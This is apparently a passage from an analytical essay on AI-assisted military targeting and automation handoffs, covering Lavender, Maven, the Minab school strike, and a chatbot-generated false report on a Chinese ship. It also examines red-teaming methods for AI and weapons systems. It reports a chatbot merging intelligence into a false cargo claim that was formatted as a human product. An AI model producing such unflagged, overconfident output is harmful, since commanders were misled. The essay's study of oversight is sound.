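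The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it used any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a similar formal procedure, in which an analyst decides whether a recommendation qualifies as a target and a more senior intelligence officer can then confirm the strike.

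The two accounts may both be true about the time spent, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they say people did. A rule that requires an independent examination doesn't prove that one took place, particularly under pressure early in a war. But the accounts contradict each other about what Lavender was for, and outsiders can't settle that without seeing the software or its logs.

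The 20-second figure is widely cited but weakly supported, because it comes from one unnamed officer and nobody has published a measured average. It is still plausible, and if it is accurate, the check was nearly useless for its main purpose. A reviewer who confirms only that the target is a man would catch cases where Lavender has marked a woman, but would approve a man who has the same name as a militant or has inherited a militant's phone.

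### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is the American system at the centre of the same debate. According to Defense One (2026), it descends from Project Maven, which Google designed in the 2010s to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, and the data company Palantir took over. The current system combines image recognition with software that manages the whole targeting process. According to Techyes, it finds possible targets, pairs them with weapons and lets users click quickly through the remaining steps.

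The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. According to Keating, Maven made possible a coordinated barrage that struck 1,000 targets on the first day.

Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model, and sources differ on what it did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Times account is more specific. The Decoder's may confuse the number of targets the software suggested with the number American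 forces struck.

Nobody has published how many people reviewed the first day's targets or how long they spent, so the 28.8-minute figure is an illustration for a list of that size, not an estimate of what happened.

### The Minab school strike

One of the 1,000 targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit it late that morning, while parents were on their way to collect their children. In *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) wrote that it was the deadliest reported strike of the war.

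Counts of the dead vary. In April, Minab's prosecutor put the final toll at 156, including 120 children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) counts 123 children, and the additional three are probably missing children whose remains searchers never found. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. KEYT noted that Iranian state media had reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, and several American outlets used a total of 175.

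The school building had once been part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that "the physical site had changed", but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it.

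The error was therefore about a decade old. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the analyst's note never reached the people who needed it because the relevant systems weren't connected. The United States failed to correct the file during years of peace, which is the best argument against blaming tempo.

Several reports suggest that haste then removed the last chances to catch the mistake. Officials told Bloomberg News in September that President Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault in the final days of February, which left less time to compile the targets. They called the strike a "cascade of preventable failures" and also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, which would mean there were fewer people to question a larger number of targets.

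According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. This part of the story closely fits the pattern of approval without checking, because the safeguard flagged the old information and officials still went ahead with the target.

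Satellite images had shown a football pitch at the school since 2017, so a reviewer who opened a recent one could probably have found the problem within a few minutes, perhaps even within the 4.8 minutes in the table's last row. A reviewer who instead spent an hour rereading the old file would have found a consistent description of a military site.

At 1.47 that afternoon, Iranian news outlets began reporting an attack on a school. Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructed the attack, argues that American forces could have reassessed the target after these reports and before they struck the area again. That would have required someone to monitor the news on a day with 1,000 targets and to have the authority to stop the next launch.

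### AI's part in the strike

In March, in the first official explanation of the deadly school strike in Iran, officials told the New York Times that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. They said new technology was unlikely to be the cause and attributed the strike to a common human error in wartime. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the mistake was probably an intelligence error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI.

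By September the emphasis had shifted toward AI. Outlook India reported that the Pentagon's investigation had found that both AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence contributed to the strike. Officials cited by Bloomberg described an "overreliance" on the technology.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In March the question was mostly whether Claude had invented a target or mistaken a school for a base, and nothing published since indicates that it did. Relying on software that passes along an old record without anyone checking it is a different failure, which can happen even when the software doesn't malfunction. Opinio Juris similarly criticizes the early debate for treating AI as a separate source of error instead of one part of a larger targeting system. Lawfare also argued that the real problem was the Defense Department's conduct, not the use of AI.

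There is still little evidence against the software, however, because the investigation remains secret. CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, and that an official blamed the delay since then on failures going back years and involving several layers. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the defence secretary's advisers would hold the document until after the elections on 3 November. Six days after the vote, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

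In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission published its conclusions. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike, that the school was the intended point of impact, and that those responsible acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The finding on the point of impact rules out a stray missile, so the error lay in choosing the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

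Official public sources don't establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, raised its priority, or only carried an entry that analysts had put on a target list long before. It is also not known who approved the strike, how long that person looked at the file, or whether the screen showed how old the file was. Without those facts, Minab is strong evidence that a dangerous error can pass through an AI-assisted process that ends in formal approval, but much weaker evidence that the AI made the error more likely.

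### Where the saved time goes

Supporters of these tools reply that AI should give officers more time for the judgements that only people can make. Targeting officers have traditionally spent much of their day collecting information from different systems, and Cooper said that AI could process in seconds what used to take hours or days.

Software that gathers information faster can give reviewers more time to judge each target, as long as the number of targets doesn't rise too much. Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers on duty around the clock and handles 100 targets a day. The reviewers can spend 288 minutes on each target, with 270 going to gathering information and 18 to judging it. If software then does the gathering almost instantly, they can handle 1,000 targets a day and still have 28.8 minutes to judge each one. At 1,600 targets a day they are back to 18 minutes, and at 5,000 they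 have less than six.

Those daily totals come from an American official who, as Techyes recounts, told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven had raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to as many as 5,000. The official did not say how much time officers gained to think about those targets. Cooper likewise presented the speed as a way to decide faster than Iran could react.

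But the American military later said it had struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, an average of about 430 a day, far below the capacity of 5,000. After the first day, commanders evidently didn't use all the speed available to them. The totals don't show whether they used the extra time for checking, ran short of munitions or had fewer targets worth hitting.

Summers concludes that Western forces cannot target at machine speed and keep their present standard of human oversight, and wants them to redesign that oversight rather than abandon it. Under this proposal, governments would agree in advance which judgements must stay with people, and would use the same technology to improve oversight. The changes to Maven after Minab are a modest example. Keating reports that Palantir upgraded the system to review its underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. Software is well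 suited to this because it can compare the dates on 1,000 files faster than a person can open one.

But if CNN's sources are right, the military already had warnings about old intelligence in February, and people bypassed them. They could bypass a new warning too. A stronger safeguard would hold back any target with an old file until a named person had looked at a recent image, and would give that person enough time to do so. This would slow approvals, so a commander who wanted 1,000 targets by midnight would have to add reviewers or accept fewer strikes.

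## Failed handoffs of control and information

More time helps an officer only if the officer knows what needs checking. Someone can spend an hour on an intelligence report without learning that a chatbot supplied its main claim, and a helmsman can spend three minutes turning a wheel that no longer moves the rudder. Both are examples of a failed handoff, where a handoff is the passing of control, or of information and its uncertainty, between machine and person or from one person to another.

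A handoff of control occurs when a person takes over a task from the machine or from another station. It fails if that person doesn't understand the situation, or if people are wrong about who or what is in charge, as when a Patriot officer ordered launchers to ready status in 2003 and one fired. A handoff of information occurs when a claim is passed from a machine to an analyst and then to a commander. It fails if something the commander needed is lost along the way, as the analyst's note about the Minab school was.

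### Taking over from a machine

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. A missile operator might see a track, recognise it as an aircraft returning to base, and expect it to turn towards the runway. People who do a task by hand develop this awareness because each decision depends on it, but people who watch a machine do the task can get through a whole shift without it.

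Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested what happens when a decision aid stops working. Participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend an answer. The experiment compared five levels of control: participants decided alone, the system made recommendations, the system acted once they agreed, the system acted unless they objected, or the system decided for them. Then the system failed and everybody had to decide unaided.

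Participants who had been working under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked manually throughout. Their situation awareness was also poorer. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the other participants but understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this was most likely because they had gone from actively working through information to passively receiving it. If so, a better display would not have helped much. Participants who kept some part in the decision lost less situation awareness.

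Choosing a route slowly does a driver very little harm, and nobody in the experiment was in danger, but the same delay would matter far more to a Patriot crew with ten seconds to decide. Later work suggests that the effect is general. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but to worsen performance when the automation failed. A military unit sees the benefits every day but the failures only rarely, so its own experience will usually favour more automation.

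### Why people get the hardest cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, as Patriot's designers did. The operator then gets less practice at the whole job but has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job needs the most skill.

Suppose that an operator classifies 1,000 tracks in a shift, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 are strange. The operator is right about 98 per cent of the ordinary ones and 70 per cent of the strange ones, so the overall score is a little over 97 per cent. The unit then buys software that handles the 980 and passes on the 20. The operator's accuracy at the new job is 70 per cent, or six mistakes in every 20 decisions, even before any loss of skill. A commander who remembers the old score will expect fewer than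 one mistake in 20. (The numbers are invented, but the commander's error would arise with any numbers in which the machine keeps the easy cases.)

Brittleness makes this worse. A brittle system performs well in the conditions its designers foresaw and fails abruptly outside them, so the person taking over gets little warning. The standard example is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airliner's speed sensors at night over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control software switched to a mode without its usual stall protection. The speed readings came back within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots was holding the nose up. The aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. French investigators found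 that the crew could have kept flying with simple, known actions if they had understood what was happening.

Those pilots at least knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but a brittle system can also fail without any handoff. Patriot's computer didn't flag the Tornado as uncertain in 2003, because the aircraft's track met every criterion for a hostile missile. A rule requiring human review of cases the computer flagged as uncertain would therefore have made no difference. Such rules help with cases that a system can detect as unusual, but they offer no protection when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

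### Which mode is active

Many systems respond differently to the same action depending on their mode. A mode error is an action that would have been right in the mode the operator assumed, but is wrong in the machine's actual mode. Sarter and Woods (1995) argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that these errors become more likely as designers add modes, particularly where the machine can change mode without a direct instruction from the operator. The operator then has to keep track of the machine's behaviour as well as the outside world.

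A small device can cause a failed handoff. On 5 December 2001, an American air controller in Afghanistan used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position, and then changed its battery. The Washington Post reported the following March that the receiver restarted showing its own location instead of the target's. The controller passed those coordinates to a B-52, which dropped a 2,000-pound bomb that killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

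The receiver worked as its makers intended and the coordinates were accurate, but the controller mistook one kind of coordinate for another. The bomber's crew received the coordinates with no indication of which kind they were, so the controller's mode error led to a failed handoff of information.

### The USS *John S. McCain*

The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was approaching the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, before dawn on 21 August 2017. The helmsman was both steering and controlling the engines from a touch-screen console on the bridge. According to the Navy's report that autumn, the captain noticed at 5.19 a.m. that the helmsman was struggling to do both. He ordered the helmsman to keep steering and a second sailor to take over the throttles at the next station, the lee helm.

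The crew unknowingly moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman found that the wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering, but the steering was working at the station alongside. The transfer had also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left.

The captain ordered the ship to slow down, which is usually a sensible response to a steering problem. But the software let the crew control the two propeller shafts together or separately, and at that moment the controls were separate. The sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept turning at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds and pushed the bow further left, towards the tanker *Alnic MC*.

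About three minutes after the helmsman's report, sailors in a compartment at the stern took over the steering and the sailor at the lee helm matched the two propeller shafts, but it was too late to prevent a collision. The tanker's bow struck the destroyer at about 5.24 and killed ten sailors in or near their sleeping quarters.

The crew had misread two modes at once, and each mistake kept them from noticing the other. Slowing down evenly would have given them more time if the ship had only lost its right rudder, and the helmsman could have steered against the turn if the shafts alone had been out of step. Someone on the bridge who saw the ship swing left had good reason to believe that the rudder had jammed, and the crew then tried to deal with a jam that had not happened.

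### Bad seamanship or a bad console

The Navy mostly blamed people. Its report found that sailors on the bridge and the senior officer responsible for training standards lacked basic knowledge of how to transfer steering between stations. Some of the sailors were on loan from a cruiser with a different steering system. The captain had also put off calling a larger, more experienced team to the bridge, against the advice of several of his officers. He and a chief petty officer later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

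The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, put more of the responsibility on the organisation. Its *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) gave the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the crew were badly short of sleep. It listed the console's "backup manual" mode among the contributing causes, because the mode let someone at one station take the steering from another station without the agreement of the person there.

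ProPublica reported in 2019 that the captain preferred manual mode because he didn't trust the new system's computerised modes. If that is right, his distrust led him to switch off a protection against the mistake his crew then made. His distrust may have been reasonable, because the system had faults. But manual mode, which he seems to have thought was simpler and safer, was more dangerous for transfers between stations.

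With a mechanical wheel and separate throttle levers, the same tired, undertrained crew might well have had some other accident in those waters, but they could hardly have had this one, because a sailor who takes hold of a throttle lever does not also take over the steering. The collision was therefore a failed handoff that bad training made likely, but better training alone would not have removed the hazard in the controls. The Navy seems to have reached a similar view, since it announced in August 2019 that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

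Although the *McCain*'s bridge had no AI and the console gave no advice, the case is good evidence about handoffs of control because the Navy and the safety board each published a detailed reconstruction from recorded data. Almost no military accident involving AI has had such a reconstruction.

### How a guess turns into a fact

A handoff of information usually fails more slowly than a handoff of control, and often nobody involved lies. Suppose a ship's cargo list includes vacuum pumps, which have thousands of industrial uses but can also be used to enrich uranium. A language model's assessment of the cargo is that the pumps "could be consistent with" an enrichment programme. The analyst shortens this to "possible enrichment components" in a draft. The report's title, which is all some recipients will read, refers to "nuclear components". An officer then tells the commander that the ship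 is carrying parts for a bomb.

Losing a number in a handoff can reverse a decision even when the evidence stays the same. A commander who believes that one such cargo in fifty is meant for a weapons programme might ask for more surveillance, but one who believes the figure is nine in ten might send a boarding party. The commander's judgement may be excellent in both cases, since only the number changed, and the correct figure was lost two steps earlier.

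Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. It also defines certain words, so that "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. But analysts can pass on only the uncertainty they have noticed, and a fluent answer from a language model makes it harder to notice. Defense One (2026) described Wharton research which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes rely on the model even when they know it is wrong. It also described a Princeton paper in which chatbots' flattering manner gave users false confidence.

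### The report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN described a failure of this kind that apparently came close to causing an armed confrontation. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a report that circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

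The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list, or manifest. According to CNN's sources, as quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot "fused together" publicly available information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions). Its conclusion that the ship was carrying nuclear components was wrong.

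The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. This step created no new error, but it may have done the most damage. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers learn to trust that format because it normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources, but here software had only copied the layout.

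According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued on its voyage.

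All of this comes from anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. The long extract from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows how many people vouched for each:

| Claim | Support in CNN's story |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
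| Military aircraft were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |

The evidence for a false report and a cancelled operation is therefore fairly strong for an anonymous story. The claim that the incident almost started a war is one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship would certainly have caused a serious dispute, but China might have responded with protests or sanctions instead of force.

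No official has publicly confirmed or denied the account. Raw Story says that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment, while Schuler says that they did not respond. US Central Command gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No investigation appears to have been published since. Two weeks after CNN's report, Keating wrote that it was still unclear exactly how the analyst had used AI or how officials found the error.

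The right remedy depends on these missing details. If the chatbot made up the cargo, a reviewer who asked to see the original manifest would have found nothing to support the claim. If it joined a real cargo entry to a real intercept about a different ship, the error would have been much harder to spot, because only the link between the records was false. It is also unclear whether the chatbot expressed doubt that the analyst failed to pass on, or expressed none.

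The most important missing fact is probably why officials looked again. A routine check before every boarding would be reassuring, even if this one came uncomfortably late, but the military may instead have been lucky that one officer found the report odd. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and there are no standard joint guidelines for catching them, which makes luck somewhat more plausible.

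### Would it have happened without AI?

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers" before AI. She described a bad officer as one who doesn't tell colleagues how uncertain the data is, or even ask where it came from.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who claimed to have worked on mobile biological weapons laboratories that he had made up. He was talking to German intelligence, and the Americans had almost no direct access to him. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the Defense Department's human intelligence service had passed on nearly 100 reports from him without checking whether he was reliable. Doubts about him didn't reach the Secretary of State,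 who presented the laboratories to the United Nations as fact.

So people can strip the source and the doubt from a claim without software, but the chatbot probably made a difference to the ship report in two ways. First, the false claim would probably not have existed without it, since no defector or informant had given the analyst a false story, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that the analyst suspected nuclear cargo beforehand. Second, according to Schneider, AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. The Americans who relied on Curveball could at least find out that his reports came from one man, to whom they had almost no access, whereas someone who reads an AI's fused answer may not know how many sources it draws on.

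Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who had the chatbot's answer and could have checked it against the manifest, but not the commanders. As far as anyone has reported, the commanders thought they were reading a human analyst's work, and people cannot rely too much on a machine they don't know was used. Even perfectly calibrated trust in chatbots would therefore not have prevented their mistake.

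The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was in a better position in 1983, when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. He knew that the warning came from a machine, and he understood the machine well enough to doubt it. He correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not pass it up the chain as a real attack. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship could not assess their report in this way until somebody asked how it had been written.

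The ship report therefore began as poor work by one analyst and became a failed handoff when it omitted that a chatbot had identified the cargo. A line at the top reading "cargo identified by a chatbot; manifest not checked" would not have corrected the analyst's mistake, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have launched aircraft based on a report with that warning.

### What a sound handoff carries

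The person who takes over a task, or receives a claim, needs to know much the same things in both kinds of handoff.

| What must be passed on | With control | With information |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Which functions the machine is performing, and what it will do if nobody acts | Whether a statement is raw data, a machine's inference or an analyst's judgement |
| Authority | Which person or station controls each function | Who checked the claim, and who may act on it |
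| Source | Which sensors the picture depends on | The original record behind each important claim |
| Confidence | Where the machine is likely to be wrong at the moment | How likely the claim is to be true, and why |
| A way to stop | An action that makes the system safe in every mode | A correction that reaches everyone who received the claim |

Pilots have a simple method for handing over control. One says "you have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first confirms it. The exchange takes a few seconds and makes it difficult for them to misunderstand who is flying. This method would have helped on the *McCain* only if the sailors had named each function separately and checked the screen, because everyone there believed they knew who was steering.

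Evidence that structured handoffs prevent harm comes mainly from hospitals. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine hospitals that taught junior doctors a fixed way to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The doctor leaving explained how ill each patient was and what to do if things changed, and the doctor taking over repeated back a summary. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so other improvements may account for part of the drop. Doctors changing shift have more time than a missile crew, but their situation is quite close to that of targeting officers changing shift.

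Labels for AI use have to go on individual claims, and they have to distinguish software that tidied a sentence from software that produced the claim, such as the one about what was in the ship's hold. A rule that analysts must mark every AI-assisted report would have caught the ship report this spring. But in a year or two nearly all reports may carry the mark, because analysts will use AI to fix grammar and layout, and readers will then ignore it. Schuler reports that different American military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. An officer who receives a report from another command therefore can't assume that its author followed the rules the officer knows.

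Statements of confidence have a similar problem. A language model will give a percentage if asked, but the figure is of little use unless someone has checked how often the model is right when it gives that figure on that kind of question. An analyst who has opened the manifest can give a more useful answer, even one as limited as "I found the item, but it has many civilian uses".

A way to stop must work even when people are confused about everything else. Slowing down should have made the *McCain* safer, but it turned the ship towards the tanker because the crew had also misunderstood the throttles. Information is also hard to stop because copies spread. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that another Iraqi source on mobile laboratories was a fabricator, but his claims still appeared in the national intelligence estimate that October because nobody had withdrawn the original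 reports. Officials stopped the aircraft and the boarding party in time this spring, but it is not known whether everyone who received the report about the Chinese ship also received a correction.

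## Do both kinds of red team miss these failures?

Hardly any published account of these incidents mentions a red team, so the incidents alone can't show that red teams miss such failures. The case for saying so rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Plan-focused red teams take the machine's output as given.
2. System-focused red teams leave the operator's judgement out of their tests.
3. A decision can go wrong even when the machine works as designed and the crew acts as trained.
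4. No other review fills the gap.

If the first three premises are true, neither kind of red team will find these failures. If the fourth is also true, nobody will find them before an accident. The first conclusion is probably right about most red teams as they work now, though they could work differently. The second is wrong about Patriot, because testers had already found much of what went wrong in the 2003 war before it began.

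### Plan-focused teams and the machine's output

The official definitions do not require a plan-focused team to accept what software produces. The British definition covers assumptions of any kind, which would include "the model will find the launchers" and "the officer will catch its mistakes". The Defense Science Board's 2003 study of red teaming went further and said that red teams could also challenge military units in training. A team with that remit could watch a Patriot crew at its drills and ask what the crew would do if the screen were wrong.

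Much depends on what the red team gets to read. Before the 2003 war, the Army's findings about Patriot's classification errors never reached the crews' training or operating procedures. A red team that worked through a battalion's papers that winter would have found nothing to suggest that the software could confuse an aircraft with a missile. It would have needed the test reports, which belonged to other organisations. Members of the Navy's submarine red team, one of the longest-lived in the department, could see the details of the programme they were criticising, and the Defense Science Board thought this access was vital to the team. A simple improvement would be to give teams that review plans the test reports on the software behind those plans.

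Even a devil's advocate who reads the plan more carefully can only point out that officers might accept wrong recommendations, and can't work out from documents how often they would. In Skitka's 1999 experiment, students had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed 65 per cent of the wrong prompts, which few people would have guessed from a description of the equipment. A commander who hears that operators "may over-trust the system", without a figure, has little reason to change the plan.

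There seems to be no published count of how often plan-focused teams question the software a plan relies on. The premise that they rarely do is therefore a reasonable inference from their methods and the material they read, and someone who has served on such a team could easily know of exceptions.

### System-focused teams and the operator

The most direct support for the second premise comes from work on civilian AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook how models, users and settings interact. A typical team tries to make a chatbot produce something harmful, but doesn't usually examine what a busy employee will do with a plausible wrong answer.

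Majumdar and colleagues base their critique on other people's research, not on a count of what red teams did, and they write about generative AI, not weapons. They think red teams miss these failures at present but could find them. In their view, red teaming began as a broad exercise in critical thinking, and AI developers have narrowed it. They want red teams to examine the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the design stage, the team would ask how users might come to over-rely on the system and how the system shows its uncertainty.

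A military example comes from a trial of new Patriot software, held after the shootdowns. According to the fiscal year 2007 report of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), testers played an insider trying to break into the system, but the system had no crew at the time. They learned something about how well Patriot resisted the intrusion, but too little about whether anyone would detect it, react to it or recover from it.

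That is almost exactly what the premise predicts, but DOT&E reported the missing crew as a defect in the test, because its own measures included detection and reaction. One limited test shows that system-focused teams can leave people out even when the rules call for them, but not that they usually do.

The best counterexample is the cyber tabletop exercise, a kind of wargame in which people talk through attacks on a system without carrying them out. The Department of War (2026) recommends it as an inexpensive way to find risks before testing. An operational team, which includes the system's users and maintainers, describes a mission step by step. An opposing team of perhaps four to eight specialists proposes cyberattacks on it. The two teams then discuss how likely each attack is to succeed, what it would do to the mission, and how the operators might work around it. Preparation takes a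 month or two, and the exercise takes three to five days. The department says one benefit is learning early what training operators need and how their screens should work.

So at least one official method puts operators in the same room as the attackers. It is still a poor way to find over-reliance, for three reasons.

In the department's worked example, a unit flies drones over a terrorist camp, and the planners explicitly assume that the operators have "full trust in the system and data links". This is sensible for a security assessment, because assuming that operators will believe forged data avoids underestimating the damage it could do. But an exercise that starts from full trust can't test whether the operators trust the system too much.

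Scoring can also miss these failures. The example scale rates each attack from 1 to 5 on how long it delays the mission, how far it degrades the system and what data it exposes. If a Patriot crew shot down a friendly aircraft because it believed a wrong classification, the event would score 1 in every column, because the mission was not delayed, the system performed normally and no data leaked. Organisers who notice this gap can add a column for wrong decisions, since the scale is only an illustration.

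The remaining weakness of a tabletop exercise is that participants say what they would do instead of doing it. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator wrote afterwards that the fire message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. They would presumably have said the same at a tabletop exercise, which would have falsely reassured everyone there.

Live exercises avoid this last problem, because a cyber red team playing the enemy does meet people at their consoles. It might even discover over-reliance by accident. For example, a team that tried to get Patriot to destroy a friendly aircraft by making it look like a missile would soon learn how readily crews fired. But the team's purpose is to find out what an attacker could do, and no attacker was involved in 2003. A team that saw no way for an enemy to produce the false classification might have dropped the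 subject.

### When the machine and the crew both do as intended

The third premise needs only one clear case, and the Tornado comes close to being one. Its flight profile met the criteria in Patriot's software, the software classified it accordingly, and the crew reacted as their drills had taught them. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley quotes the Army's board of inquiry as calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The board was criticising the standard, which the crews may well have met.

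Software can work as designed, however, and still have a faulty design. Engineers usually say that software has failed when it doesn't meet its written requirements, and by that test Patriot's classifier did not fail when Patriot shot down the Tornado. But the RAF board thought the classifier's criteria were much too broad, which is a fault in the design. A team that checks software against its requirements will approve a classifier whose requirements are wrong.

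The F/A-18 is a weaker example for the gap argument than the Tornado. If radar interference created a false track, as Hawley believes, most people would call that a malfunction, and investigators also reported breaches of launch procedure.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, one of the researchers behind the West Point study, argues that the main dangers of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, and that putting a person in front of the machine creates a false sense of security. But she also gives an example in which deferring to the machine is right. F/A-18 pilots keep both hands off the control stick during carrier takeoffs, because the computer flies the launch better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely.

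A reviewer will find much the same instruction in that pilot's procedures and a Patriot crew's, which is to let the computer do it. The instruction is sound in one case and dangerous in the other. To tell which is which, the reviewer has to know how often each computer is wrong and whether the person using it could notice in time. Kahn thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to find this out because they control how their people test, train on and use equipment.

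### What Patriot's testers already knew

Many people other than red teams reviewed Patriot. Operational testers tried successive versions with soldiers at the controls, and from the mid-1980s specialists assessed the system under MANPRINT, the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. If the fourth premise were true, none of these reviewers would have noticed anything wrong.

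Testers noticed a lot, including the software's classification errors. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, cites an account by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that testers had found the software could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, the error that killed the Tornado's crew.

The MANPRINT record is less straightforward. After Hawley's team explained the shootdowns, the officer responsible for Patriot's requirements pointed out that the Army had been doing MANPRINT work for more than 20 years and asked, "How did we miss all of the things you wrote about". The team went back through the assessments and test reports. Hawley reports that many of the human problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier test results, but the MANPRINT specialists "did not raise a red flag". When a problem did come up, the usual response was to call it an isolated training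 issue that units could sort out later, though mostly they never did.

Hawley found no discussion of two problems in the MANPRINT assessments. Crews were losing the ability to supervise an increasingly automatic system, and the system required more expertise than they had. He also found no mention of the *Vincennes* or of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, although people in both cases had faced similar problems with automation and specialists elsewhere had written about both at length.

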